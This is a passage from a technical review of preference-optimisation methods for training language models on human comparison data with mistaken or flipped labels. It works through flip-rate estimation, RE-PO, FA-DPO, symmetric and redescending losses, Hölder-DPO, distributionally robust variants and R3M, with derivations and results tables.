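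The reward network fits its training comparisons almost perfectly, so hardly any of them would look like flips. Okabe and colleagues therefore estimate the flip rate on held-out data. They split the comparisons into five parts, keeping all votes on a comparison together, and train on four parts at a time. Training adjusts the reward network and a flip rate jointly. They then discard this flip rate, freeze the network and compute its margins on the remaining part.

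Next they re-estimate the scale of those margins together with a provisional flip rate. An overconfident network gives large margins to pairs it gets wrong, and without this step its mistakes would look like flips. A prior keeps the scale from growing without limit. Finally, they calculate a probability distribution for ε between 0 and 1/2, averaging over plausible scales. They set the distribution's width to match how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample.

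To check the method, they took 2,714 comparisons labeled by a numerical score and reversed a known share of the labels at random. They also ran the same procedure with an approximate margin from Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for diffusion models, whose exact probabilities are too hard to compute.

| Labels reversed | Estimate, exact margins | Estimate, approximate margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
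| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

With exact margins, the 95% interval contained the true rate in all three cases with flips, although the estimate for a true rate of 20% was nearly 8 points too high. With approximate margins, every estimate was about 20 points too high, so a poor margin can produce a large estimated flip rate even when no labels are flipped.

For the experts' labels, the estimate was 5.0%, with an interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The interval treats the learned reward as fixed and the comparisons as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. About 21% of the votes disagreed with the numerical score for flat bands, and Okabe and colleagues conclude that mistakes alone can't explain this. The estimate supports their conclusion for random slips, but it doesn't include mistakes that most experts share, because the network would learn those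 as part of their preferences.

### RE-PO: estimating flips during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the flip rate while training a language model. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with a hidden variable, which here is whether each label was flipped. The full model has one flip rate per annotator, but the steps are the same with a single rate.

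The expectation step calculates the probability that each label is flipped, given the current margin:

P(flipped) = εσ(−m)/[εσ(−m) + (1 − ε)σ(m)].

With ε = 0.1, a label at m = −2 has σ(−m) = 0.881 and σ(m) = 0.119, so the probability that it was flipped is 0.0881/(0.0881 + 0.1073), or 0.45. The label is surprising, but flips are rare enough that it is still slightly more likely to be genuine. The probability of a flip is 0.5 at m = −2.2 and 0.94 at m = −5.

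The maximisation step then trains the language model on both versions of each record, weighting the recorded label by w = 1 − P(flipped) and its reverse by 1 − w. It also sets ε to the average flip probability across the data. In practice, Cao and colleagues update the model and ε after every batch, moving ε only a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

If the flip rate is below one half, a low w doesn't turn training towards the preference opposite to the label, though Cao and colleagues write that it does. Right after the expectation step, the pull towards the label is w − σ(m), which equals the pull of the flip likelihood and is always positive. At m = −5 it is 0.057 − 0.007 = 0.05, so the label has little effect, but that effect still favours the labelled preference. Any push in the other direction has to come from other records. So EM doesn't prevent memorisation either, since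 a network that can fit each record separately lowers the loss by raising every margin, and the estimated flip rate then sinks towards zero.

They prove that if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match those of the clean preferences, ε converges to the true flip rate from any starting value between 0 and 1. The only exception is a model that gives every pair even odds. The result holds because the likelihood has a single peak in ε when the margins are fixed.

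Calibration is hard to achieve, and without it the estimated flip rate can be wrong. Suppose the true difference in every pair is 1, nobody flips a label, and the model estimates the difference as 2. The model predicts that the better response will win 88% of the time, but it wins only 73%, so the estimated flip rate is 20%. In DPO, the scale of the margins depends on β and on how long training has run. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so each label's flip probability equals the assumed ε regardless of the label.

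In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, without adding any flips. They applied RE-PO to DPO and three other preference losses. They then measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised the win rate in all eight combinations of model and loss, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral, from 28.5% to 35.5%.

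That 7-point gain depends on the settings, which included a starting flip rate of 10%. With starting rates of 1%, 25% and 45%, the win rate was between 30.9% and 31.4%, less than 3 points above DPO. The speed of the updates to ε mattered about as much. The chosen settings were also the best ones on this benchmark's length-corrected win rate, so a new user would probably gain less than 7 points.

One of the other losses, IPO, normally pulls each margin towards a fixed target with a squared penalty. To turn this penalty into a probability, RE-PO subtracts the loss for the recorded label from the loss for the reversed label and applies σ to the result. The squared terms cancel, leaving an ordinary logistic model with no target. RE-PO therefore changes IPO even when ε is zero, so its gain of 4.7 points on Llama can't all be credited to how it handles wrong labels.

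Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, where the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gains were similar with a different language model as the judge. In a separate test with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they added known amounts of random noise to UltraFeedback and found that the estimated reliability stayed close to the labels' agreement with GPT-4o as the noise increased. This is the best evidence that the estimate of ε works in a language model, although the method assumes random noise.

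### FA-DPO: flips that depend on features

Xu and colleagues replace the constant ε with a logistic function of the record,

ε(x, y₁, y₂) = σ(ω·h(x, y₁, y₂) + ω₀),

where h lists features and training learns the weights ω. For length, the features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between them. Two similar features describe how probable the responses are under the language model, and two more describe their rewards. The method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), puts this ε into the flip likelihood and alternates between training the flip model and the language model.

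Here a record's estimated flip probability can exceed one half, and the pull then changes direction. At ε = 0.8 and m = 2, for instance, the pull is −0.23, so training moves the model away from the recorded label.

Two proofs support the method. One shows that training on flipped data leads to the same preferences as training on clean data if the flip model is right. The other shows that the flip model converges quickly to the correct weights if the language model's preferences are right. Each proof assumes that the other half of the method has already succeeded. In practice, alternating between the two models needs a good start, so a warm-up phase trains the flip model first, using what the language model has learned early on. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

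For the main experiments, Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal scores and flipped labels according to a randomly chosen function of the features. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured how often its implied rewards picked the right response in clean test pairs:

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
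| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The uniform-rate methods help little here, and rDPO does worse than chance when 40% of labels are flipped. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a much clearer gap between responses, DPO's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 58.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, while FA-DPO's fell only from 99.6% to 98.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, DPO reached 65.0% accuracy and FA-DPO 78.9%, and their win rates against the model before preference training were 56.1% and 68.5%.

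FA-DPO is, oddly, no less accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%, probably because of how the flips were made. Xu and colleagues used the function to give each pair a score between 0 and 1, then reversed the label of every pair that scored above 0.8. A method that finds this cutoff can correct the reversed labels without losing information. Random flips at 40% destroy information permanently, and making up for them on close pairs would take about 25 times as many labels. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but the experiment still only shows how well the method handles flips that follow a learnable rule, which human mistakes may not.

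The results without added flips are closer to ordinary use. FA-DPO was about 5 points more accurate than DPO on UltraFeedback, but its win rate was practically the same, at 66.9% against DPO's 67.0%.

### When the flip model is wrong

The length features in FA-DPO stay the same if the two responses swap places, so they can model annotators making more mistakes when lengths differ, but not annotators favouring the longer response. If annotators comparing equally good responses automatically pick the longer one 10% of the time and otherwise choose with even odds, the longer response wins 55% of the time. With equal rewards, the flip likelihood predicts 50% for any value of ε, because flipping a choice made with even odds leaves the odds even. It can fit the data only by giving length a positive reward, the same mistake the logistic fit makes.

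A constant flip rate also fails when errors occur only on hard pairs, as the pattern of dissent in HelpSteer3 suggests they do. The clean easy pairs force the estimate of ε close to zero, and the likelihood reduces to the ordinary logistic one regardless of the errors on hard pairs. If a developer instead sets ε to 10% by hand, the fitted differences on easy pairs grow towards infinity.

Sincere disagreement is the most troubling case. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators prefer a terse answer by 3 units and 40% prefer a chatty one by the same amount. A logistic fit puts the terse answer's reward 0.37 above the chatty one's. A flip likelihood with ε = 0.4 fits the data equally well with a reward difference of 3, and treats the minority's votes as mistakes. If both answers are equally likely under the reference model and β = 1, the trained policy would give the chatty answer about 5%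 of the time, compared with 41% under the logistic fit.

A single flip rate for the whole dataset would rarely be estimated as high as 40%, because that would be inconsistent with the pairs on which everyone agrees. A feature-dependent rate can be 40% on questions of style and near zero elsewhere. This flexibility helps capture real patterns of error, but it also makes it easier to mistake a minority's taste for error.

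## Which loss functions limit the effect of surprising choices?

A developer can choose a loss function that gives very surprising labels little influence, whatever their cause. Unlike a flip likelihood, this approach doesn't require an assumption about how errors arise. Some of these losses have the same minimum with and without uniform flips, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. In experiments with artificial flips, they usually beat ordinary DPO by a few percentage points. The main drawbacks are that many of these losses exaggerate weak preferences, and that training may never correct a mistake once the model is confident in it.

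### Bounded and redescending pulls

A loss has a bounded pull if no label's pull can exceed a fixed limit, however surprising the label is. The logistic loss has a bounded pull but is not redescending, because its pull does not fall back towards zero at very negative margins.

The alternatives come from three families. The first is based on symmetric losses such as the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), which Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use to train language models in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. The ROPO loss from Liang and colleagues mixes the sigmoid loss with the logistic one. In the second family, Hölder-DPO, from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with a power. The third family, distributionally robust losses, changes the weights of records or labels. It includes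 Dr. DPO (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*) and DPO-PRO (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*).

| Loss | Pull at m = −2 | Pull at m = −5 | Pull at m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, (1 − m)² | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic (DPO, and DPO-PRO with one label per pair) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
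| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Ramp (a straight slope between m = −1 and 1, flat elsewhere) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, average label probability 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.00006 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.00000001 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant only changes the size of the training steps, so the trend within a row matters more than the differences between rows. The Cauchy link and the flip likelihood are also redescending, with pulls of 0.19 and 0.05, respectively, at a margin of −5.

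A redescending pull doesn't by itself undo the shrinkage that flips cause. Take the squared probability error, (1 − σ(m))², whose pull is 2σ(m)σ(−m)². If the better response wins a share p of the recorded choices, the pulls in the two directions balance when

p · σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)² = (1 − p) · σ(−Δ)σ(Δ)², which gives σ(Δ) = p.

The logistic fit has the same solution. With a true difference of 4 and 10% of labels flipped, both losses settle at 2.05.

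### Why uniform flips cancel in a symmetric loss

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K for every m. For the sigmoid loss K is 1, because σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. Flipping a label turns m into −m, so with a flip rate of ε the expected loss is

(1 − ε)E[ℓ(m)] + εE[ℓ(−m)] = (1 − ε)E[ℓ(m)] + ε(K − E[ℓ(m)]) = (1 − 2ε)E[ℓ(m)] + εK.

If ε is below one half, this is a positive multiple of the clean loss, plus a constant, so the same parameters minimise both. The result holds for both linear models and neural networks.

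The logistic loss isn't symmetric. It grows without limit at negative margins but never falls below zero at positive ones, so ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) can't stay constant. The sum is 1.39 at m = 0 and 10.0 at m = 10. A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line. If ℓ is convex, so is its mirror image ℓ(−m), but symmetry makes ℓ(−m) equal to K − ℓ(m), which is concave, and only a straight line is both convex and concave. The straight-line loss 1 − m is known as the unhinged loss. It gives every label a pull of 1 and has no minimum unless something limits the size of the rewards.

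The proof also assumes the same flip rate for every record. If the rate varies, the expected loss becomes E[(1 − 2ε)ℓ(m)] plus a constant, so records with more frequent flips count for less, and those with a rate above one half count in the wrong direction. Nishimori and colleagues argue that their method also covers systematic bias, such as an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's. They reason that swapping the two responses reverses the label, so different error rates for the two positions average out. This works for a bias towards the left side of the screen when responses appear in random order, but not for a bias towards GPT-4, because swapping the responses doesn't change which one GPT-4 wrote.

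A bias towards length causes the same problem. In the earlier example, a careless annotator picks the longer response in 10% of records, and the logistic fit gives one standard deviation of length 14% as much weight as one standard deviation of quality. The best linear fit under the sigmoid loss reduces that figure to about 9%.

### A correct ranking without the sizes

Symmetric losses can recover which of two responses is better, but not by how much. If annotators choose the better response with frequency p, the expected sigmoid loss is p − (2p − 1)σ(Δ), where Δ is the fitted difference between the better response and the other. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so Δ goes to infinity whether p is 51% or 99%.

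Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is still enough to improve a policy. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by w = exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward, and then rescales them. Its gain in average true reward over the reference model is

Cov(r_true, w)/E[w],

with both averages taken over the reference model's responses. If r ranks the responses correctly, w rises with the true reward, so the covariance is positive. The guarantee applies with unlimited data, and it only promises a policy better than the reference model, which may still be far from the best one.

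The guarantee assumes that any two responses can appear as a pair in the data. The earlier example with four responses shows why this assumption is needed. Annotators compare A with C, B with D, and D with C. A symmetric loss pushes A above C, B above D, and D above C, but these constraints allow either order of A and B. The logistic loss could use the sizes of the differences to order A and B, but it ordered them wrongly when labels were flipped.

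The sizes of reward differences also matter when a policy can't adjust each response separately. The earlier example was a habit that slightly improves 90% of answers and badly damages the rest. A reward that reflects only whether each answer got better or worse, and not by how much, would favour that habit.

### How well symmetric losses and ROPO work

Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes. With 40% of labels flipped, models trained with the sigmoid loss picked the larger digit in 68.8% of test pairs, compared with 70.8% for the ramp loss and 58.3% for the logistic loss. Without added flips, the figures were 91.2%, 92.2% and 89.8%, while the unhinged loss reached only 77.7%.

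After 100 passes, the logistic model had probably memorised many wrong labels. The symmetry proof doesn't rule out the same memorisation with the sigmoid loss, because it averages over all possible flips, and a network that fits every label in one dataset still reaches the lowest possible loss. The sigmoid loss's vanishing gradient is the more likely protection. Once the model has learned the general rule, the gradient from a wrong label is too small to make it learn an exception.

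They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 records from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its responses with reference responses. The table gives win rates with 0% and 40% of labels flipped. The rDPO runs used the true flip rate.

| Method | HH-RLHF, 0% | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
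| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on HH-RLHF and 5.2 points higher on UltraFeedback at the higher flip rate. These figures average ten rounds of response generation, apparently from one training run per setting, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

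The ROPO loss is the DPO loss plus α times the sigmoid loss, all multiplied by 4α/(1 + α)² so that the largest pull is 1. Because of the DPO part, the pull of a surprising choice never reaches zero. With α = 14, it falls to about a quarter of its peak and stays there. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO part deliberately, partly because its softer preferences might prevent a language model from discriminating against minorities. For a pair that annotators split 60 to 40, the fitted difference is 0.41 under the logistic loss. ROPO exaggerates it to 2.04, and under the sigmoid loss it grows without limit.

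The full ROPO method also removes the records with the highest losses and generates new pairs to replace them. On Mistral-7B with 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, DPO had a win rate of 82.7% and the ROPO loss alone had 86.3%. Filtering raised this to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%. In this test the loss improved the win rate about twice as much as filtering did, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without added flips, the loss alone did slightly worse than DPO (89.2% against 90.6%), though the DPO figure came from a previously published model.

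ROPO's lead was much larger on a summarisation dataset, at 75.8% against 49.6% with 40% of labels flipped. With no added flips, it still led by 79.0% to 63.0%. Liang and colleagues take that lead as a sign that the dataset already contains a lot of noise, but ROPO's filtering and new pairs could help for other reasons.

### How Hölder-DPO works

Ordinary DPO fits the recorded choices by minimizing KL divergence, whose logarithm gives a single implausible label a very large loss. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* instead uses the density power divergence, a member of the Hölder family, which includes several robust alternatives to KL. It replaces the logarithm with σ(m)^γ, which always lies between 0 and 1.

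The divergence also contains a second term that sums the model's probabilities, raised to the power 1 + γ, over all possible records. This sum is too hard to compute, so the paper replaces it with an average over the dataset. The loss for one record is then

−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ).

In the paper's influence function, a wrong label's effect is its effect in DPO multiplied by σ(m)^γ. The loss above has a slightly different pull, γ(1 + γ)σ(m)^γσ(−m)², with an extra factor of σ(−m). For very surprising labels, this factor is close to 1 and σ(m)^γ is close to 0, so the pull vanishes either way.

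At the default setting, γ = 2, the loss is also symmetric. The pull is 6σ(m)²σ(−m)², which is the same at m and −m, and ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = −1. By the earlier proof, uniform flips therefore don't move the minimum. At γ = 1, the loss is the squared probability error minus 1, so minimizing it on a repeated pair reproduces the flipped frequencies. This difference is consistent with the paper's results on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, where the average reward was 0.898 at γ = 1 and 0.942 at γ = 2.

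The symmetry depends on the rough approximation of the second term, which the paper lists as a limitation. If that term instead summed over both possible labels for each pair, the loss at γ = 2 would also be a form of squared probability error and would no longer be symmetric.

### Is Hölder-DPO the first redescending loss?

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* describes Hölder-DPO as the first alignment loss with a provable redescending property. It compares Hölder-DPO with DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, and concludes that none of the five is redescending. The comparison omits the sigmoid loss, whose pull of σ(m)σ(−m) equals the paper's formula with γ = 1. It also omits the flip likelihood that Christiano and colleagues used for reward models in 2017.

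The verdict on Dr. DPO is doubtful too. Its loss is

−β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)),

and differentiating it gives each record a pull of

σ(m)^(1/β′)σ(−m)/(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)).

The numerator is again the Hölder-DPO formula, with γ = 1/β′. It approaches zero at very negative margins, while the average stays well above zero as long as the model's preferences match most labels. At β′ = 1, the loss on the full dataset has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss. The paper's conclusion is right only when each training batch contains a single record, because the average then cancels the discount and Dr. DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

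Hölder-DPO may still be the first preference loss derived from this property and proved to have it, but developers already had losses that behave this way.

### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels from the trained model's probabilities. In simplified form, the estimate is

ε = 1 − mean(σ(m)) · mean(σ(m)^γ)/mean(σ(m)^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every correct label a probability near 1 and every flipped label a probability near 0, the first mean is the share of correct labels and the other two means cancel. The method then flags that share of the records, starting with the least probable labels.

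The formula doesn't distinguish flipped labels from honest close calls. Suppose nobody flips a label, every pair has a true difference of 2, and the model has learned this difference exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response still wins 12% of the time, and the formula with γ = 2 gives an estimated flip rate of 10%. If training pushes the margins towards infinity, as a symmetric loss does, the estimate rises to 12%.

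The tests in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* mostly avoid this problem. In the first test, GPT2-large continued film reviews from the IMDb website, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, labeled them without noise, and then flipped 10% to 40% of the 10,000 training labels. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate. Its estimate of the flip rate ε was accurate up to 20% but then leveled off, reaching only 24% when the true rate was 40%.

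On Golden HH, the cleaned-up version of Anthropic's data, Hölder-DPO's estimates and flagged labels were almost perfect. The preferred responses in this dataset come from GPT-4, so a model can detect a flipped label from the style of the responses. Hölder-DPO also had the highest win rates with both language models tested. With one of them, Phi-2, it was the only method whose responses beat the GPT-4 ones more than half the time.

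The largest models were trained on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of labels flipped. On the 12-billion-parameter NeMo, the win rate was 0.647 for Hölder-DPO, 0.620 for Dr. DPO, 0.602 for DPO and 0.599 for rDPO. On the smaller Ministral-8B, it was 0.631 for Hölder-DPO and 0.580 for DPO.

For the original HH-RLHF labels, without added flips, the estimate was about 25%. Removing the flagged records improved every method, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. This supports using the method as a filter but doesn't show that a quarter of the labels were wrong. Among the removed records, the researchers often found harmful requests where both responses gave the information, so neither was a good choice. Removing such pairs could help even if the labels matched the annotators' preferences. The paper also acknowledges that the method treats minority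 opinions as noise, which makes it unsuitable for questions where disagreement is legitimate.

### Distributionally robust losses can point either way

Distributionally robust optimisation usually trains a model for the worst case among datasets similar to the real one. The worst case gives more weight to records the model fits badly, which makes sense if the model will serve people who are rare in the data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this approach to shifts in preferences between training and deployment. The approach is a poor defence against label flips, because wrong labels are among the records the model fits badly.

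Dr. DPO gives surprising labels less weight because its formula picks the version of the dataset with the highest likelihood. A smaller β′ reduces their weight further. Wu and colleagues describe this method, too, as preparing for the worst case, although picking the highest likelihood is the opposite.

DPO-PRO trains against a worst case, but only in the labels. It starts from an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer the first response, for example from several votes or a reward model. It then moves q towards whichever response has the lower reward under the current model, by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the strength. So DPO-PRO gives the more surprising label extra weight. This penalizes the size of the reward difference, most strongly when annotators are nearly evenly split. With ρ = 0.1, the best fit gives both responses equal reward whenever q is between about 35%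 and 65%.

Most preference datasets have a single label per pair, so q is 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. A developer can smooth the labels first, but the method then resembles cDPO, which doesn't discount wrong labels.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with a small model, Phi-3-mini, using label probabilities from a reward model. The table gives win rates according to that reward model:

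| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

The DPO-PRO paper claims that its method wins at every noise level on the reward model's measures, but Dr. DPO is ahead at 30%. At 60%, most labels are wrong, so DPO-PRO may lead only because it learns less from them. In a second task, models wrote rules for deciding which people a health programme should call. DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons without flips and 63.9% with 30% of labels flipped. Flips are unlikely to have improved the model, so these results are probably too noisy to rank the methods.

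Dr. DPO has done better than DPO in other tests, but not clearly better than simpler corrections such as rDPO. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flipped 30% of the labels in an instruction dataset. On LLaMA2-7B, the win rates were 56.8% for DPO, 61.6% for Dr. DPO and 62.1% for rDPO. On Qwen3-4B, they were 46.3%, 52.5% and 50.4%, in the same order.

### What a vanishing pull costs

With the sigmoid loss, as with the Cauchy link and the flip likelihood, the starting point can determine which minimum training reaches. Suppose a reward model has a single weight, for the number of citations. In 80% of records the winner has one more citation than the loser, and in the other 20%, which are mistakes, it has ten fewer. The model can end up with a positive weight, which contradicts 20% of the labels, or a negative one, which contradicts 80%.

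With a starting weight of zero, every record has a pull of 0.25, but the mistaken records have ten times the feature difference, so they outweigh the rest and training goes to the worse minimum. With a starting weight of 1, training reaches the better minimum. The logistic loss has a single minimum at a weight of −0.13, which is also wrong but much less extreme.

DPO starts with all margins at zero, where the sigmoid loss can't yet distinguish right labels from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues analyse when to reduce weights in their own method, which reweights individual words or word fragments. They show that under uniform flips, reducing weights is sure to help if the flip rate exceeds the average probability that the model gives to the reverse of the true label. That average is 50% at the start, so the condition fails for any flip rate below one half, and reducing weights removes more good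 information than noise. The condition holds later, once the model has learned most clean pairs. This suggests starting with the ordinary loss and then either switching to a redescending one or gradually increasing the weight reduction.

Correct labels on difficult pairs also lose influence, and more sharply than under the Cauchy link. At a margin of −5, a correct label has about 150 times less influence under the sigmoid loss than under the logistic, and about 3,700 times less under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2. In tests by Nishimori and colleagues, the sigmoid loss did no worse than DPO on unflipped data, so the harm may be small on average. But a failure on a few unusual pairs would barely change average win rates.

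The strength of the discount is also hard to choose. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* reports the following results for Hölder-DPO with 40% of the film-review labels flipped. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were flipped | Flipped labels that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
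| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

With γ at its default of 2, the method flags few correct labels but misses almost half the flips. With γ at 6, it estimates the flip rate almost exactly but flags more correct labels. The researchers could check this because they had flipped the labels themselves. On a real dataset, a developer who raises γ and sees the estimate go up can't tell whether it has moved closer to the true rate or past it.

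## Can individual wrong labels be found and corrected?

Methods that correct individual labels can find many of the flips that go against a large difference in reward, but no method can reliably find flips on close pairs if each pair has only one label. In simulations, the best of these correction methods fits rewards much more accurately than ordinary DPO but barely more accurately than the flip likelihood. Because these methods check each label against a model trained on the same labels, they can miss a bias across the whole dataset and can treat a sincere minority preference as an error.

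### What one label can reveal

Suppose someone knows the true rewards, and two responses differ by d. A clean label favours the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped label favours it with probability σ(−|d|). If clean and flipped labels are equally common, the best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it favours the worse response. Luo and colleagues prove that even this rule fails with probability

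1/(1 + e^|d|).

The error is 38% at a difference of 0.5, 12% at 2 and 0.7% at 5.

When fewer than half the labels are flipped, as is usually the case, the lowest possible error in identifying flips is the smaller of the flip rate ε and 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true reward difference between the two responses. With 10% flips and a difference of 2, it is best to flag nothing, which is wrong 10% of the time, because flagging every label that favours the worse response would be wrong 12% of the time. At this flip rate, flagging those labels reduces the error only when the difference exceeds 2.2. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 2, the best rule finds about 26% of the flips, and about a third of the labels it flags are ordinary errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

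Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder than finding one. If all n pairs differ by d, the expected number of mistakes is about n·e^(−|d|), which becomes small only when |d| exceeds log n. With 20,000 pairs that all differ by 5, the best rule makes about 134 mistakes. HH-RLHF has roughly 170,000 records, so log n is about 12, and at that difference annotators would choose the worse response about once in 160,000 comparisons. Luo and colleagues also prove that if a fixed share of pairs have differences below some limit, and flips are as common as clean labels, the chance of finding exactly the right set of flips falls to zero as the dataset grows.

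Repeated labels help most when one fault affects all the labels on a pair, as when a bug swaps two columns. At a difference of 2, the majority of three votes is wrong about whether the pair is reversed 3.9% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 1.4% of the time. If each vote can flip independently, more votes show which response people prefer, but not whether a particular dissenter made a mistake or sincerely disagreed. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), a paper on labels for search results, notes that disagreement can signal an error where only one answer can be correct, but that this requires several labels per item.

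Measuring partial reliability also requires repeated labels. Suppose that labels on one pair record the annotator's true preference 70% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A single label is compatible with almost any reliability. With 100 labels and a reward difference of 5 between the responses, the estimate would be accurate to within about 9 percentage points. With a reward difference of 1, it would be accurate to within about 21 points.

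### R3M: a shift for each comparison

R3M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, learns the shift δᵢ in each record's margin along with the reward model. To stop the shifts from explaining away every label, it adds an ℓ1 penalty, which charges λ for each unit of shift and keeps many shifts at exactly zero. The loss for one record is

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|, with λ between 0 and 1.

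Training alternates between the shifts and the reward model. For a fixed margin, the best shift is

δ = max(log[(1 − λ)/λ] − m, 0).

A label whose margin is above log[(1 − λ)/λ] gets no shift. For any other label, the shift raises the effective margin to that value, where the pull is λ. R3M is therefore equivalent to a logistic loss that caps each label's pull at λ.

The choice of λ involves a trade-off. With λ = 0.6, only labels with a margin below −0.41 get a shift, but a label at a margin of −5 still has a pull of 0.6. On a pair with a true difference of 4 and 10% flips, the fitted difference is 2.48, only slightly better than the 2.05 from logistic loss. With λ = 0.1, it is 4.34, close to the true value. But λ = 0.1 also shifts labels that the model agrees with, up to a margin of 2.2, and it raises the fitted difference from 0.41 to 2.64 on a pair that annotators split 60 to 40. The method's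 advantage over redescending losses is that the problem stays convex for a linear reward, so the starting point doesn't matter.

The theorem behind R3M doesn't show that the method can find wrong labels. Its error bound includes the term s/n, the share of the n records that are corrupted. The bound therefore approaches zero only if that share does as the dataset grows, for instance by falling from 1% of 10,000 records to 0.1% of a million, but annotators don't become more careful when a dataset is larger. The theorem also sets λ to 1/n in a formula that averages the loss over n records, which corresponds to λ = 1 for a single record. At that value every shift is zero, and R3M is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with a limit on the size of the rewards.

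### How R3M performs

The first experiments used three simulated robots, with labels generated from a known reward. The researchers corrupted the labels in three ways. One made the Bradley-Terry choices more random, and another gave more weight to the last moments of each clip, as a forgetful viewer might. The third reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest reward differences in each training batch.

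R3M did better than the logistic loss in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, corruption and severity. The table shows results for errors on the easiest pairs, as a share of what a robot achieves when trained on the true reward. Each cell lists the logistic loss first and R3M second.

| Robot | 6% of labels reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.09, 0.21 |
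| Ant | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.21, 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.08, 0.16 |

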